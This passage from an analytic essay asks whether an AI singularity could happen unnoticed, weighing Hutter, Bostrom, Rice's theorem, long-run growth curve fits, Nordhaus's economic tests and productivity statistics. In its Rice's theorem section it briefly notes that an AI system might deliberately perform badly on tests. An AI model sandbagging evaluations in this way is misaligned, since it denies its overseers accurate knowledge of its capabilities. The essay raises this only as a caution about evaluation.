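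The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't follow that outsiders would learn nothing. Full compression is an ideal, since no general method finds the shortest description of every file, and programs usually have to unpack data before they can work with it. Data that looks random can also be informative. A spy who intercepts encrypted messages, for example, may still learn who is talking to whom and how often. Outsiders who had built the machines, watched them speed up and then lost track would know much more than someone who came across the noise without that history. Hutter himself expects outsiders to observe faster thinking and possibly rising intelligence up to a certain point. His argument therefore supports the claim that outsiders could not follow the later stages of an explosion, but not that its beginning would be invisible to them.

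Hutter also describes a case in which outsiders could follow everything. If intelligence has an upper limit and humans are already close to it, insiders would differ from humans mainly in speed, and outsiders could understand slow-motion recordings for as long as anyone could make them. He thinks it unlikely that humans are that close to the limit.

The noise would matter more to latecomers who knew nothing of the machine's history. A brilliant society and a broken computer could both produce random-looking output, so the output alone would barely help the latecomers tell which they had found. They could learn more from what the machine achieved, just as someone who can't follow a grandmaster's moves can still see who wins, but only if the machine did something in the outside world.

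### Inward and outward explosions

An inward explosion turns a fixed amount of matter into increasingly efficient computers, while an outward explosion turns more and more matter into computers of the same efficiency. Hutter thinks an inward explosion might look like a black hole from a safe distance, an interesting physical phenomenon that no longer resembles a society. In an outward explosion, outsiders would compete with the machines for resources, lose, and try to flee, until the machines expanded too fast for anyone to escape.

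People would notice an outward explosion even if they did not understand it. If computers use a thousandth of the world's electricity and their number doubles every year, they would need all of it after ten years. Long before then, people would notice the new power stations, rising prices and blackouts. They might blame speculators or a bad government. But the claim that people could see an explosion without recognising it is much weaker than the claim that nobody could observe it.

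Only a purely inward explosion could be invisible in principle, and Hutter's own assumptions make even that difficult. Factories would have to make the better computers, and he expects outsiders to see a "massive but incomprehensible transformation of matter". A software explosion on existing machines would be easiest to hide because it would need no new factories, but Hutter considers an explosion with fixed computing power implausible. Eth and Davidson's estimates for fixed hardware leave open whether he is right. Hutter also described the technological growth of his own time as both inward and outward, because people were making more computers as well as faster ones.

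A completely sealed explosion would also matter very little to outsiders. Thorstad describes the singularity as a fundamental discontinuity in human history, after which people's fate depends largely on how they interact with artificial agents. Programs sealed off from people would not bring about a singularity in this sense, however intelligent they became. If they began to design drugs or run power stations, they might change human history, but outsiders could trace the effects.

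### How the verdict depends on the scale

Even people who could observe everything might disagree about whether intelligence had exploded, because they might measure it on different scales. Hutter illustrates this with games. In noughts and crosses, programs can easily learn the perfect strategy, so no amount of computing power leads to an explosion. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it would take far too much computation, so programs can only get closer to it.

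Suppose chess intelligence is measured on a scale I, where perfect play scores 1, and the best program at time t has I = t, with t running from 0 to 1. On this scale, progress is steady and there is no explosion. If the same programs are measured by 1/(1−I) instead, the score rises slowly at first and then goes to infinity as t approaches 1, which is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense.

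Hutter doesn't say what I measures, but suppose it is the share of moves that a program plays perfectly. Then 1/(1−I) is the average number of moves for each mistake. Someone who needs a perfect game might care about a third quantity, the chance of playing 40 perfect moves in a row (if mistakes are independent):

| Time | I | 1/(1−I) | Chance of 40 perfect moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | about one in a trillion |
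| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 | 67% |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 96% |
| 1 | 1 | infinite | 100% |

All three columns rank the same programs in the same order. One shows steady progress, one shows a singularity, and one shows almost no change for a long time, then a sudden jump that levels off.

Hutter finds the original scale more plausible because a program at t + 0.001 seems only slightly more intelligent than one at t. But this assumes that equal steps on that scale are equal amounts of intelligence, which is the point in dispute. Changing from 1/(1−I) to I removes the infinity altogether, whereas a logarithmic scale turns exponential growth into a straight line but can't make an infinite quantity finite. So saying that intelligence exploded means little until someone specifies a quantity, such as mistakes per move or hours per task.

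Hutter's preferred general measure scores an agent by how well it achieves goals, averaged over all possible environments, with simpler environments counting for more. The score lies between 0 and 1, so intelligence on this measure can never become infinite. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run. Hutter doesn't think this rules out dramatic consequences, because a tiny advantage near the maximum might decide which agent survives or gains power, just as a split second can decide a race. People could therefore see their world change completely while the score barely changed.

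### The event-horizon comparison

In 2026, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave Business Insider a different reason why people might not know when they had entered the singularity. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him comparing this to falling into a black hole. A traveller would "glide over" the event horizon and everything would seem the same as before, even though, as Business Today's *One Way Only* (2025) explains, no signal can come back from beyond it. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement and did not claim that people had crossed such a line.

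In his version, the insider fails to notice the crossing, whereas Eden used the same image to describe outsiders who can't see in. Both are true of real black holes. A distant observer sees the traveller slow down and never quite reach the horizon, while the traveller crosses it in a finite time by their own watch. Hutter notes that his accelerating society would reverse this, because the insiders would experience endless time while only a finite time passed outside.

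Bostrom is right that passing a point of no return need not feel like anything. A rower above a waterfall may not notice when she passes the last place from which she could have reached the bank, because the water looks the same as it did a minute earlier. But she will soon find out, and so will a traveller who falls into a black hole. Nobody could survive for much more than a minute after crossing the horizon of the one at the centre of our galaxy. The comparison therefore supports the claim that a point of no return could pass unnoticed much better than the claim that the outcome could.

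*The event horizon is near*, a short blog post, adds that the horizon always appears to be further down to someone falling in. People might similarly keep expecting the singularity after it had begun, but they would also expect it if it had not begun, so the expectation is not evidence either way. The analogy doesn't support claims that the crossing has already happened, either. The Debrief's *We Are Past the Event Horizon* quotes Sam Altman's claim that "the takeoff has started", but if the crossing feels like nothing, his claim must rest on something other than the experience of crossing.

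For a black hole, there is another way. The horizon of a non-rotating black hole with mass M lies at the radius

r = 2GM/c²,

where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. For a black hole as heavy as the Sun, this is about three kilometres. A traveller who knows the mass and their own position can work out when they cross, as long as nothing else falls in and moves the horizon outwards.

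The singularity has no such formula, and people don't agree on what one should measure. The Week describes the singularity as the point at which humans can no longer keep up with AI's improvement of itself, while Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* describes it as the point beyond which humans can't predict or control technology. People might lose the ability to predict AI systems years before they lose the ability to switch them off. The Week also quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who complained that none of the executives who had declared the singularity had defined it. Even a shared test may not be enough. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported on two South African experts who agreed on the test but disagreed on whether it had been met.

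It is also unclear whether society has a point of no return like a black hole's. Hutter considered a spaceship just outside the horizon, which could escape in principle but is doomed in practice if its engine is too weak. He thought a singularity might already be unavoidable in the same way, because governments struggle to resist technology and market forces. That depends on what people can still decide to do, so the boundary would move if they changed their minds. *Is This the Singularity?* suggests that Vinge may not have intended a strict analogy with black holes, and it is probably best to read Bostrom the same way.

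### Rice's theorem

Another argument for invisibility comes from the theory of computation. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem showing that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. People sometimes conclude that no general procedure can decide whether a program is superintelligent.

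That conclusion is correct, provided that superintelligence depends only on behaviour and at least one possible program has it. Someone with a perfect tester could take a superintelligent program S and any other program P, and write a combined program that runs P first and, if P finishes, then behaves exactly like S. The combined program is superintelligent if P finishes, and never does anything useful if P runs forever. They could therefore find out whether P ever finishes by testing the combined program. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this, so the perfect tester can't exist.

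The same proof works if S is a program that adds two numbers. No general procedure can decide whether any given program adds correctly, but people can still check a pocket calculator. Rice's theorem only rules out a method that handles every possible program, including those designed to defeat it, without ever making a mistake or giving up. Judging one particular system requires much less. Researchers can study how its developers built it, give it problems that the best humans have failed to solve, and check its answers. They can also defeat the trick in the proof by setting a deadline. If the combined program has to answer within a day, they can run it for a day and see whether it does.

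Tests also can't cover every task, and a system might deliberately perform badly. Examiners face both problems with human candidates too. These problems are reasons to be cautious about a particular result, but they don't show that getting one is impossible.

### Making visibility part of the definition

*The Advent of Technological Singularity* (Lara, Lizcano and colleagues, 2019) rules out an unnoticed singularity by definition. It requires that someone achieve artificial general intelligence, that it be possible to replicate it, and that it become visible. Defining an illness as a condition that a doctor has diagnosed would rule out undiagnosed illness in the same way, but people could still be ill without knowing it.

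They do give a reason to think an explosion would be visible, which is that people can't keep secrets. They cite the legend about the discovery of irrational numbers and a proverb that one person can keep a secret, but once four people know it, even the cat does. This is a reasonable argument that a large company couldn't hide a singularity from outsiders. It doesn't apply to a singularity that people see but fail to recognise, or one too gradual to notice, because then nobody has a secret to reveal.

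Lara and colleagues also offer what they call a metric for how near the singularity is. They list nine capacities, including learning, creativity and reasoning, and seven milestones in AI, such as Deep Blue's victory at chess in 1997. They assign subjective probabilities for how strongly each milestone supports each capacity, combine them with Bayes' theorem, and average the nine results to get 83 per cent. They interpret this as the probability that artificial general intelligence will come about, without specifying when.

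The average is hard to justify. Two of the nine capacities stayed at 50 per cent because none of the milestones were relevant to them, and a third reached only 60 per cent. If general intelligence requires all nine and they are independent, one should multiply the probabilities, which gives about 14 per cent. None of the nine capacities concerns visibility, so a system could have all nine without anyone knowing whether it met the third condition.

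## Fitting growth curves to long-run data

Lara and colleagues gave no date for their 83 per cent, so events in any particular year can't prove them wrong. Other writers have estimated dates by fitting a curve to centuries of population or economic output figures and extending it into the future. The best known of these forecasts gave a date of 13 November 2026, which has now passed.

### The 1960 forecast

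In a 1960 paper in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department argued that human populations might not grow as other populations do. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply more slowly as the bottle fills, because they compete with one another. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might feed itself better and therefore grow faster. This assumption gives the same growth equation as an intelligence explosion, with people in place of AI systems.

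They collected 24 estimates of world population, covering almost two thousand years, and found that the best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is so close to one, the population roughly doubles each time the remaining time halves. It becomes infinite 87 per cent of the way through 2026, on 13 November, a Friday. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was evidently a joke, as Roodman (2020) remarks in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. But the fit was close, with a typical error of about 7 per cent, and the three calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years from the evidence available to him.

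The growth columns below give the yearly average since the previous row:

| Year | Fit (billions) | Recorded (billions) | Growth in the fit | Recorded growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 7.0% | 1.2% |

For three decades, the forecast looked, if anything, too low. In 1987, Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) dates the start of population falling behind the forecast to around 1993. By 2000 the fit was 13 per cent too high, nearly twice its typical error, and by 2020 it was more than three times the actual population.

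Someone comparing growth rates could have seen the curve failing by 1987, the year of Umpleby's article, rather than about 2000, when the failure appeared in the population totals. Population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968, according to Roodman, and has since halved. Between 1974 and 1987 it was already slower than the curve required, but the total stayed above the curve because it had started the period above it. The feedback behind the curve had broken down because people in richer societies were having fewer children.

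### Later fits to population and output

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, used United Nations population figures up to 1998, estimates of world output and six stock-market indices. A simple curve reached infinite population in 2078. Adding oscillations that speed up as the date approaches moved the best estimate to 2056. To test how stable this estimate was, they refitted the curve without a few of the earliest or latest figures. Seven of the eight versions gave dates in the range 2052 ± 10. The eighth, which used figures only up to 1970, gave a noticeably different date.

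They thought it remarkable that population and output led to roughly the same date. But the output figures came from the economist J. Bradford DeLong, who derived the older ones from population estimates, as Hanson (1998) explains in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. The two series could therefore hardly have differed much for early history. They also used the stock-market fit to forecast that the Dow Jones index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, but it ended 2020 at about 30,600.

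Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted that a single curve was the right fit for long-run growth. He fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC. The best hyperbola had an average error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. A combination of three exponentials, which he called hunting, farming and industry, had an average error of 1.7 per cent. Some of that improvement is unsurprising, because his model has eight adjustable numbers, compared with three for a hyperbola.

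In Hanson's preferred model, the economy doubles every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 under farming and every 6.3 under industry. If the next mode brings a similar jump, the economy would double in about two weeks, and he expected this within a century. He based the estimate on three earlier jumps, one of which starts from the growth of animal brains. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson writes that the results only "weakly" suggest a new mode. He also tested the model on data that ended in 1900. It predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but output grew 37-fold. The model had the right doubling time for industry but put the transition forty years too late, so Hanson trusted its growth rates more than its dates.

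Hanson's model also suggests how a transition could be too gradual to notice. A new mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy. Scientific journals, for example, have doubled in number about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. In one of his illustrations, a new mode raises the growth rate in 2040 by less than 0.4 per cent of its previous value, and in 2041 by 6 per cent. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year would then grow at about 3.2 per cent, which few people would notice. By 2047, however, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

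In a study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, David Roodman fitted a model to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. The model included random shocks, so each simulated history had its own plagues and lucky inventions. The median year in which output became infinite was 2047, and the chance that it never would was 1 in 10^69, assuming the model is right. When Roodman used the model to predict each figure from earlier data alone, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was far higher than predicted, and four figures since 1990 were lower than predicted. The model does badly on much of the period for which the data are best.

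Output has stopped accelerating for now. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, its doubling time shrank from 1,000 years to 15 by 1975, but the next doubling took 20 years. Roodman's figures give 19 years for the doubling that ended in 2019. In the version of *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* posted in May 2026, Roodman (2026) keeps his median of 2047 and contrasts it with the more usual expectation that growth will settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less.

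These studies reach different conclusions about whether the Industrial Revolution was a break in growth. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) finds that it had no effect on the path of growth, while Hanson treats industry as a new growth mode and Roodman thinks the nineteenth century broke with the past. If researchers still disagree about this two centuries later, long-run curves are unlikely to show whether a similar break began last year.

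### Kurzweil's countdown charts

Kurzweil drew his curves through events instead of population or output. His chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots how long ago each major event in the history of life and technology happened against the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line that falls towards the present.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with growth curves, had compiled many of these events himself. Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* describes how he combined lists from twelve sources with one of his own into a set of "canonical milestones". But in *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) was unhappy with Kurzweil's book and complained that singularity writers neglect to verify their data and estimate the uncertainties. The milestones are quite uncertain. Modis notes that each date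 is generally an average over a cluster of events, so the gaps between milestones depend on which events are grouped together.

People also remember the recent past in more detail, which can produce the same line by itself. Suppose someone lists an event from 1,000 years ago, one from 500 years ago, one from 250, and so on. Each gap is half the age of the event before it, so the points form a straight line, and the gaps shrink to nothing today. A monk who made such a list in the year 1000 would have got the same line, with the gaps shrinking to nothing in 1000. We could learn from the line how people choose events, but very little about whether history was speeding up.

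The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a related point in a 2006 essay on his site, The Technium. A logarithmic axis that counts years before the present stretches out the most recent years without limit, so any such chart will seem to show a singularity now. Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the present. The blogger Kevin Drum extended it, and according to the version of Kelly's essay in Veneer Magazine, the extended chart suggested that the singularity was already happening.

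Modis drew a different conclusion from the milestones. He fitted an S-curve to them and estimated that change had peaked around 1990. The same events can therefore support either a future singularity or a slowdown that has already begun.

### Telling an exponential from an S-curve

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis argues that natural processes that look exponential always turn out to follow S-curves. The standard S-curve is the logistic,

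L = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))),

where K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and m is the date at which L reaches half the ceiling. Long before m, it is almost identical to the exponential E = K·e^(r(t − m)). Dividing L by E gives

L / E = 1 − L/K,

so the S-curve falls below the exponential by exactly the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 1 per cent of the ceiling it is 1 per cent below, and at 10 per cent it is 10 per cent below. With a ceiling of 100 and an initial doubling time of two years, the two curves look like this:

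| Year | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 6.9 | 10 | 11.1 |
| 8.6 | 16.7 | 20 |
| 13.3 | 50 | 100 |
| 19.6 | 90 | 900 |

If measurements can be wrong by 20 per cent, a single reading can't distinguish the curves until the exponential is 20 per cent above the logistic. This happens when the logistic reaches a sixth of its ceiling (16.7 against 20, with a ceiling of 100). In this example, absolute growth peaks less than five years later. More readings would help if their errors were independent, but historical estimates are often copied from one another, and von Foerster's group had to discard some for that reason. Analysts also have to estimate the exponential from the same data, which makes the gap between the curves look smaller.

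Modis says that once an S-curve visibly bends away from the exponential, only about a tenfold increase remains, which matches the row at 10 per cent of the ceiling. But nobody can use his rule before the bend, because a process at 1 per cent of its ceiling looks much the same as one at a millionth. Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves and expects a new technology to take over whenever an old one levels off, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. Data from before the bend can't show whether that will happen either.

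Roodman described a deeper version of the problem in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a forum post about premodern growth. If an analyst assumes some curve plus an unexplained error, "every model then fits", even a curve shaped like the Manhattan skyline, because the error can account for any gap between the curve and the data. Roodman's own model avoids this by specifying how random shocks build up over time, but he admitted that the data may be too poor for elaborate mathematics to add much to ordinary argument. The population figures for early periods are partly guesswork. He quotes Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose estimates are among the most widely used, as jokingly admitting that they occasionally made numbers up.

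### Why the present always looks like a turning point

Kelly also argued that an exponential always seems to shoot up to infinity "just about now". If a quantity doubles every ten years, it was an eighth of its present size thirty years ago and will be eight times as large in thirty years. On a graph scaled to today's value, the curve looks flat in the past and almost vertical in the future. A graph drawn a century ago, scaled to the value at that time, would have looked the same.

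Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, used this argument in 2026 against claims that the singularity had arrived. He told Live Science that treating the impression of being at a critical point as evidence is a very bad idea, because people would have that impression anywhere on an exponential curve. The impression is therefore about equally likely whether or not the singularity has arrived.

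The argument applies only to exponentials, though. On a hyperbola, the doubling time depends on the date. By the 1960 fit, population would double in about 34 years from 1960 and then again in about 17. A change in the doubling time could therefore be evidence that a turning point has arrived, but a steep graph alone doesn't show such a change. The change can show up while it is still going on, though noisy data may delay this for years, so Seth's other view, that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight, seems too strong as a general rule.

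In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil told Kelly that he had in mind an event horizon, not a point of infinity. This fairly answers the objection that exponentials never become infinite. But a smooth exponential has no horizon, so the date depends on a threshold that someone chooses, such as when a computer matches a human brain, and critics can dispute that threshold even if the curve fits the data perfectly.

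### What a missed date refutes

Population did not keep following the 1960 curve up to 2026. This refutes that forecast but not hyperbolic growth in general, because anyone can fit a new curve. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a slightly larger exponent and a doomsday around 2100 also fit the data reasonably well. A forecaster can always replace a failed date with a later one, but each missed date should make people trust the method less.

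Johansen and Sornette argued that effects like friction always smooth out a mathematical singularity in real systems. A coin spinning on a table, for example, wobbles faster and faster until friction stops it. They therefore took the slowdown in population growth after 1970 as a sign that humanity had entered the transition to a new regime. This is possible, but continued acceleration would have supported their theory too. Unless they say in advance when growth should slow and by how much, the slowdown is hardly evidence for a transition.

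Roodman's forecast is easier to test, though not quickly. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that his model gives a 50 per cent chance of annual growth of at least 30 per cent by 2043. If growth has not come near that level by then, his model will have given that outcome a probability of one half, and a model of steady growth a probability close to one. The likelihood ratio would be about one half, so someone who had thought the two models equally likely should still give Roodman's a one-in-three chance.

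Curves of this kind are even less useful for detecting a singularity that has supposedly already begun but has no date and no agreed measure. World output could follow its usual path while AI systems rapidly improved themselves inside one company, just as it barely departs from that path in the first years of Hanson's new mode. More detailed economic statistics, such as those in the tests proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, are more likely to show an early change.

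## Economic statistics and the precedent of the Industrial Revolution

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) looked for signs of a singularity that would appear in economic statistics while growth was still ordinary. He defined an economic singularity as a rapid rise in growth once improvements in information technology and AI cross some boundary. He set the threshold at growth of 20 per cent a year, roughly eight times the recent American rate.

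### Nordhaus's tests

His model has two inputs. One is labour, which grows slowly or not at all, and the other is information capital, such as computers and software, which technology improves quickly. Output growth is an average of the growth in the two inputs, weighted by their shares of income:

g(Y) = α·g(K) + (1 − α)·g(L),

where g means "growth rate of", Y is output, K is capital (counting a better computer as more capital), L is labour and α is capital's share. If capital grows by 10 per cent a year and labour does not grow, output grows by 3 per cent when α is 0.3 and by 8 per cent when α is 0.8.

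Whether α rises depends on how easily firms can replace workers with capital. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate for AI research. If the elasticity is above one, capital's share of income grows as capital improves. Output then grows faster, leaving more to invest, so capital grows faster too. If it is below one, capital's share shrinks and the slow growth of labour limits the growth of output.

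Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 and technology that improves capital by 10 per cent a year. Growth rose sharply after about 70 years. Robin Hanson points out in his blog post *Failed Singularity Model* that the rate of innovation never changes in this model. A singularity of this kind would come from decades of gradual substitution, without any breakthrough for people to notice.

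The model led Nordhaus to six tests, which he applied to US data that mostly ended in the mid-2010s:

| What should happen before a singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Firms can easily replace labour with capital | Ambiguous (elasticity close to one) |
| Productivity growth rises | Failed (it peaked in the 1950s) |
| Capital's share of income rises | Passed, slowly |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Failed (the ratio fell slightly) |
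| Information capital makes up more of all capital | Passed, slowly |
| Productivity rises outside information technology, because official figures miss improvements in computers | Failed |

Two of the tests were passed, but only weakly. Capital's share had risen by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000. In the simulation, growth exceeds 20 per cent when capital's share exceeds 80 per cent, and at that pace the share would reach this level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would need more than a century. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, though he admitted that projecting trends in this way is primitive. Linear projection is especially unreliable here because the theory predicts that the trend will bend.

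The tests also depend on the growth model used. In the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter objected that Nordhaus used fairly short runs of data and made strong assumptions about how technology changes an economy. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a newer model in which AI systems improve as they accumulate data, and growth in data and growth in capital reinforce each other until output becomes infinite in finite time. This can happen even if capital is initially a poor substitute for labour, so an economy could fail the first test and still be heading for a singularity.

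The last test in the table bears most directly on whether a singularity could go unnoticed. In 2015 Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, complained that people didn't appreciate what was happening in Silicon Valley because they had no good way to measure it. Nordhaus agreed that official figures understate some improvements, such as those in mobile phones. But if computers became five times as useful and statisticians recorded no change, a hospital that bought them would seem to treat more patients with the same equipment, so measured productivity would rise in health care instead. Nordhaus found no broad rise of this kind. This is a good argument against a hidden boom in the tools that businesses buy, but it doesn't cover tools that AI companies keep for themselves.

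### The latest figures

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated in *Productivity and Costs* (August 2026) that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.2 per cent higher than a year earlier. It had grown by 2.1 per cent a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but equal to the average since 1947.

Capital's share looks more unusual. Workers received 52.9 per cent of output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The remaining 47.1 per cent includes depreciation and mineral royalties as well as returns on machines. If that share kept rising at the pace Nordhaus used, it would reach 80 per cent in about 2096, so a decade of new data has hardly changed his projection.

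The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* continues three of Nordhaus's tests and adds other indicators, such as interest rates and electricity generation. In July 2026, the lab saw "no decisive evidence" of a transformation. It rated two of its twelve indicators as strong evidence (capital's share of income and the share of software and research in firms' fixed assets), four as mild evidence, and six as neutral, including output growth and productivity growth.

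The "strong" rating is probably too generous for those two indicators. The lab estimates each indicator's trend up to 2019, then simulates what would have happened if the trend had stopped in 2010. It calls the evidence strong if the latest reading is at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations. An indicator that has climbed for decades can therefore be rated strong just because it kept climbing, and the lab notes that both of these have continued their historical trends. It chose this baseline so that persistent trends would count as evidence. But an old trend was quite likely to continue whether or not a singularity was coming, so the likelihood ratio is close to one.

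The lab dropped Nordhaus's test of the ratio of capital to output because it was unsure whether a singularity would raise or lower the ratio. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output, which would raise it. The lab thinks each unit of capital would eventually produce more, which would lower it. The difference depends partly on whether a better computer counts as more capital. Until economists agree on this, someone who believes a singularity is happening could count either a rise or a fall as passing the test.

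Erik Brynjolfsson, the lab's director, has been more optimistic than its tracker suggests. In February, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported his view that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and the economy was entering a "harvest phase". The Bureau's August figures instead show business productivity growth slowing from 3.0 per cent in 2024 to 2.2 per cent in 2025.

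It is also unclear how much of the growth comes from AI. Ma cites an economist at Capital Economics who credits AI because output in information and communication technology rose while employment in the sector fell. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the pattern across industries looks more like firms letting go of workers they had kept on during the pandemic. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites research at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that finds underlying productivity gains close to zero after excluding the effect of investment such as data centres.

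Investment might give earlier warning than productivity. Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* starts from the $380 billion that the five largest US technology firms spent on capital projects in 2025. In its model, the investment projected through 2027 implies a possible boom that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. That figure reflects what the firms are betting on, and they could invest just as heavily even if the boom never came.

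### How national accounts can miss a local explosion

National accounts add up the whole economy, so a small sector can explode without changing the total much. Suppose one sector's output grows tenfold every year while everything else stands still:

| Year | Sector | Everything else | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 99.9 | |
| 1 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 0.09% |
| 2 | 1 | 99.9 | 0.9% |
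| 3 | 10 | 99.9 | 8.9% |
| 4 | 100 | 99.9 | 82% |

At the end of year 1, the sector makes up 0.1 per cent of the economy. Its next tenfold increase adds 0.9 percentage points to growth, about the difference between American productivity growth in 2024 and in 2025. Economists would notice a good year but could easily attribute it to something else, although two years later the sector's effect would be impossible to miss.

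That assumes steady prices. If the sector's price falls by nine-tenths whenever its output grows tenfold, customers spend no more on it than before. Measured at the old prices, the sector adds 0.9 points to growth, but at the new prices it adds only 0.09. The index in the US national accounts averages the two methods, which gives about 0.5. The sector adds the same half point each year after that, so total growth never accelerates. Nordhaus found a mild version of this in US consumption, where the sectors with the fastest-falling prices were taking a slightly smaller share of spending, which reduced overall growth by roughly 0.1 points a year.

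Research inside an AI company may show up even less. Statisticians generally value software that a firm writes for its own use at the cost of writing it. If the same staff and computers produce a system ten times as good as the last one, recorded output stays the same until the company sells something based on it.

The figures also arrive late and then change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its estimates of hours worked downwards for every quarter from the spring of 2024 to the autumn of 2025. Its estimates of output stayed the same, so productivity turned out to have grown faster than first estimated.

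### Solow's paradox and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, which became known as Solow's paradox. According to Gulf Times' *Measuring AI's economic impact* (2025), digital technology nearly doubled US productivity growth, to 2.5 per cent, in the second half of the 1990s. That was about ten years after Solow's remark and more than forty after the first commercial computers.

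Productivity growth later slowed again. In his 2024 book, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, Kurzweil called this a "sticking point" for the idea that technology was starting to destroy more jobs than it created. If fewer people were producing the same output, measured productivity should have been rising quickly.

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain such delays with the "productivity J-curve". A major new technology is of little use until firms have retrained their staff and reorganised their work around it, and national accounts mostly leave out this investment. Suppose a firm has 100 employees and sells 100 units a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its procedures around AI, so sales fall to 90. Statisticians see the same hours and 10 per cent less output. When the ten return to their usual work, the firm sells 120 units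 and measured productivity rises by a third, so the dip and recovery form a J on a graph.

This plausibly explains why a useful technology might lower measured productivity at first. But it makes the statistics much harder to use as a test, because weak productivity growth could mean either that a transformation is in its early years or that none is happening.

How much this matters depends on whether the delay has a stated limit. Suppose the claim is that a transformation began in 2024 and will show up in the statistics after a delay of up to 20 years, with every length equally likely. There is then a 90 per cent chance that the statistics still look ordinary in 2026. If they would certainly look ordinary without a transformation, the likelihood ratio is 0.9, so ordinary statistics in 2026 are only weak evidence against the claim. The ratio falls to 0.5 by 2034 and to zero by 2044. Someone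 who sets no limit on the delay can keep the ratio at one indefinitely.

Brynjolfsson's description of a harvest phase is easier to test because it implies that the productivity gains have begun to arrive. If productivity growth falls back to 1.5 per cent for the rest of the decade, he was probably wrong.

### Whether people noticed the Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution is the best precedent for a transformation that people recognized late. Historians usually date its start to about 1760 in Britain, and some of the best economists in history lived through it without foreseeing where it would lead.

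Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo all wrote during the Industrial Revolution, but none of them predicted the enormous rise in living standards that followed. Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's first commercial steam engines began work. He described an early steam engine, but he expected growth to come mainly from trade and the division of labour. He thought a country could eventually acquire all the wealth its soil, climate and location allowed, and that wages and profits would then both be low. In 1798 Malthus argued that population would keep pressing against the food supply, which would hold most people near subsistence. In 1817 Ricardo predicted that a growing population would have to farm poorer and poorer land, so that rents would rise and profits would fall until investment stopped.

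They had some excuse, because growth was slow. In the 1980s and 1990s, the economic historians Nick Crafts and Knick Harley revised estimates of British growth downwards. They found that a few industries, such as cotton, grew extremely fast while most of the economy changed little, so income per head rose by only about half a per cent a year or less until around 1830. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) models a possible AI boom using a more recent estimate, that English productivity growth rose from about 2 per cent to 5 per cent a decade. Over a working life of 40 years, productivity would rise by about 8 per cent at the old rate and 22 per cent at the new one, a difference that a few bad harvests or a war could easily hide.

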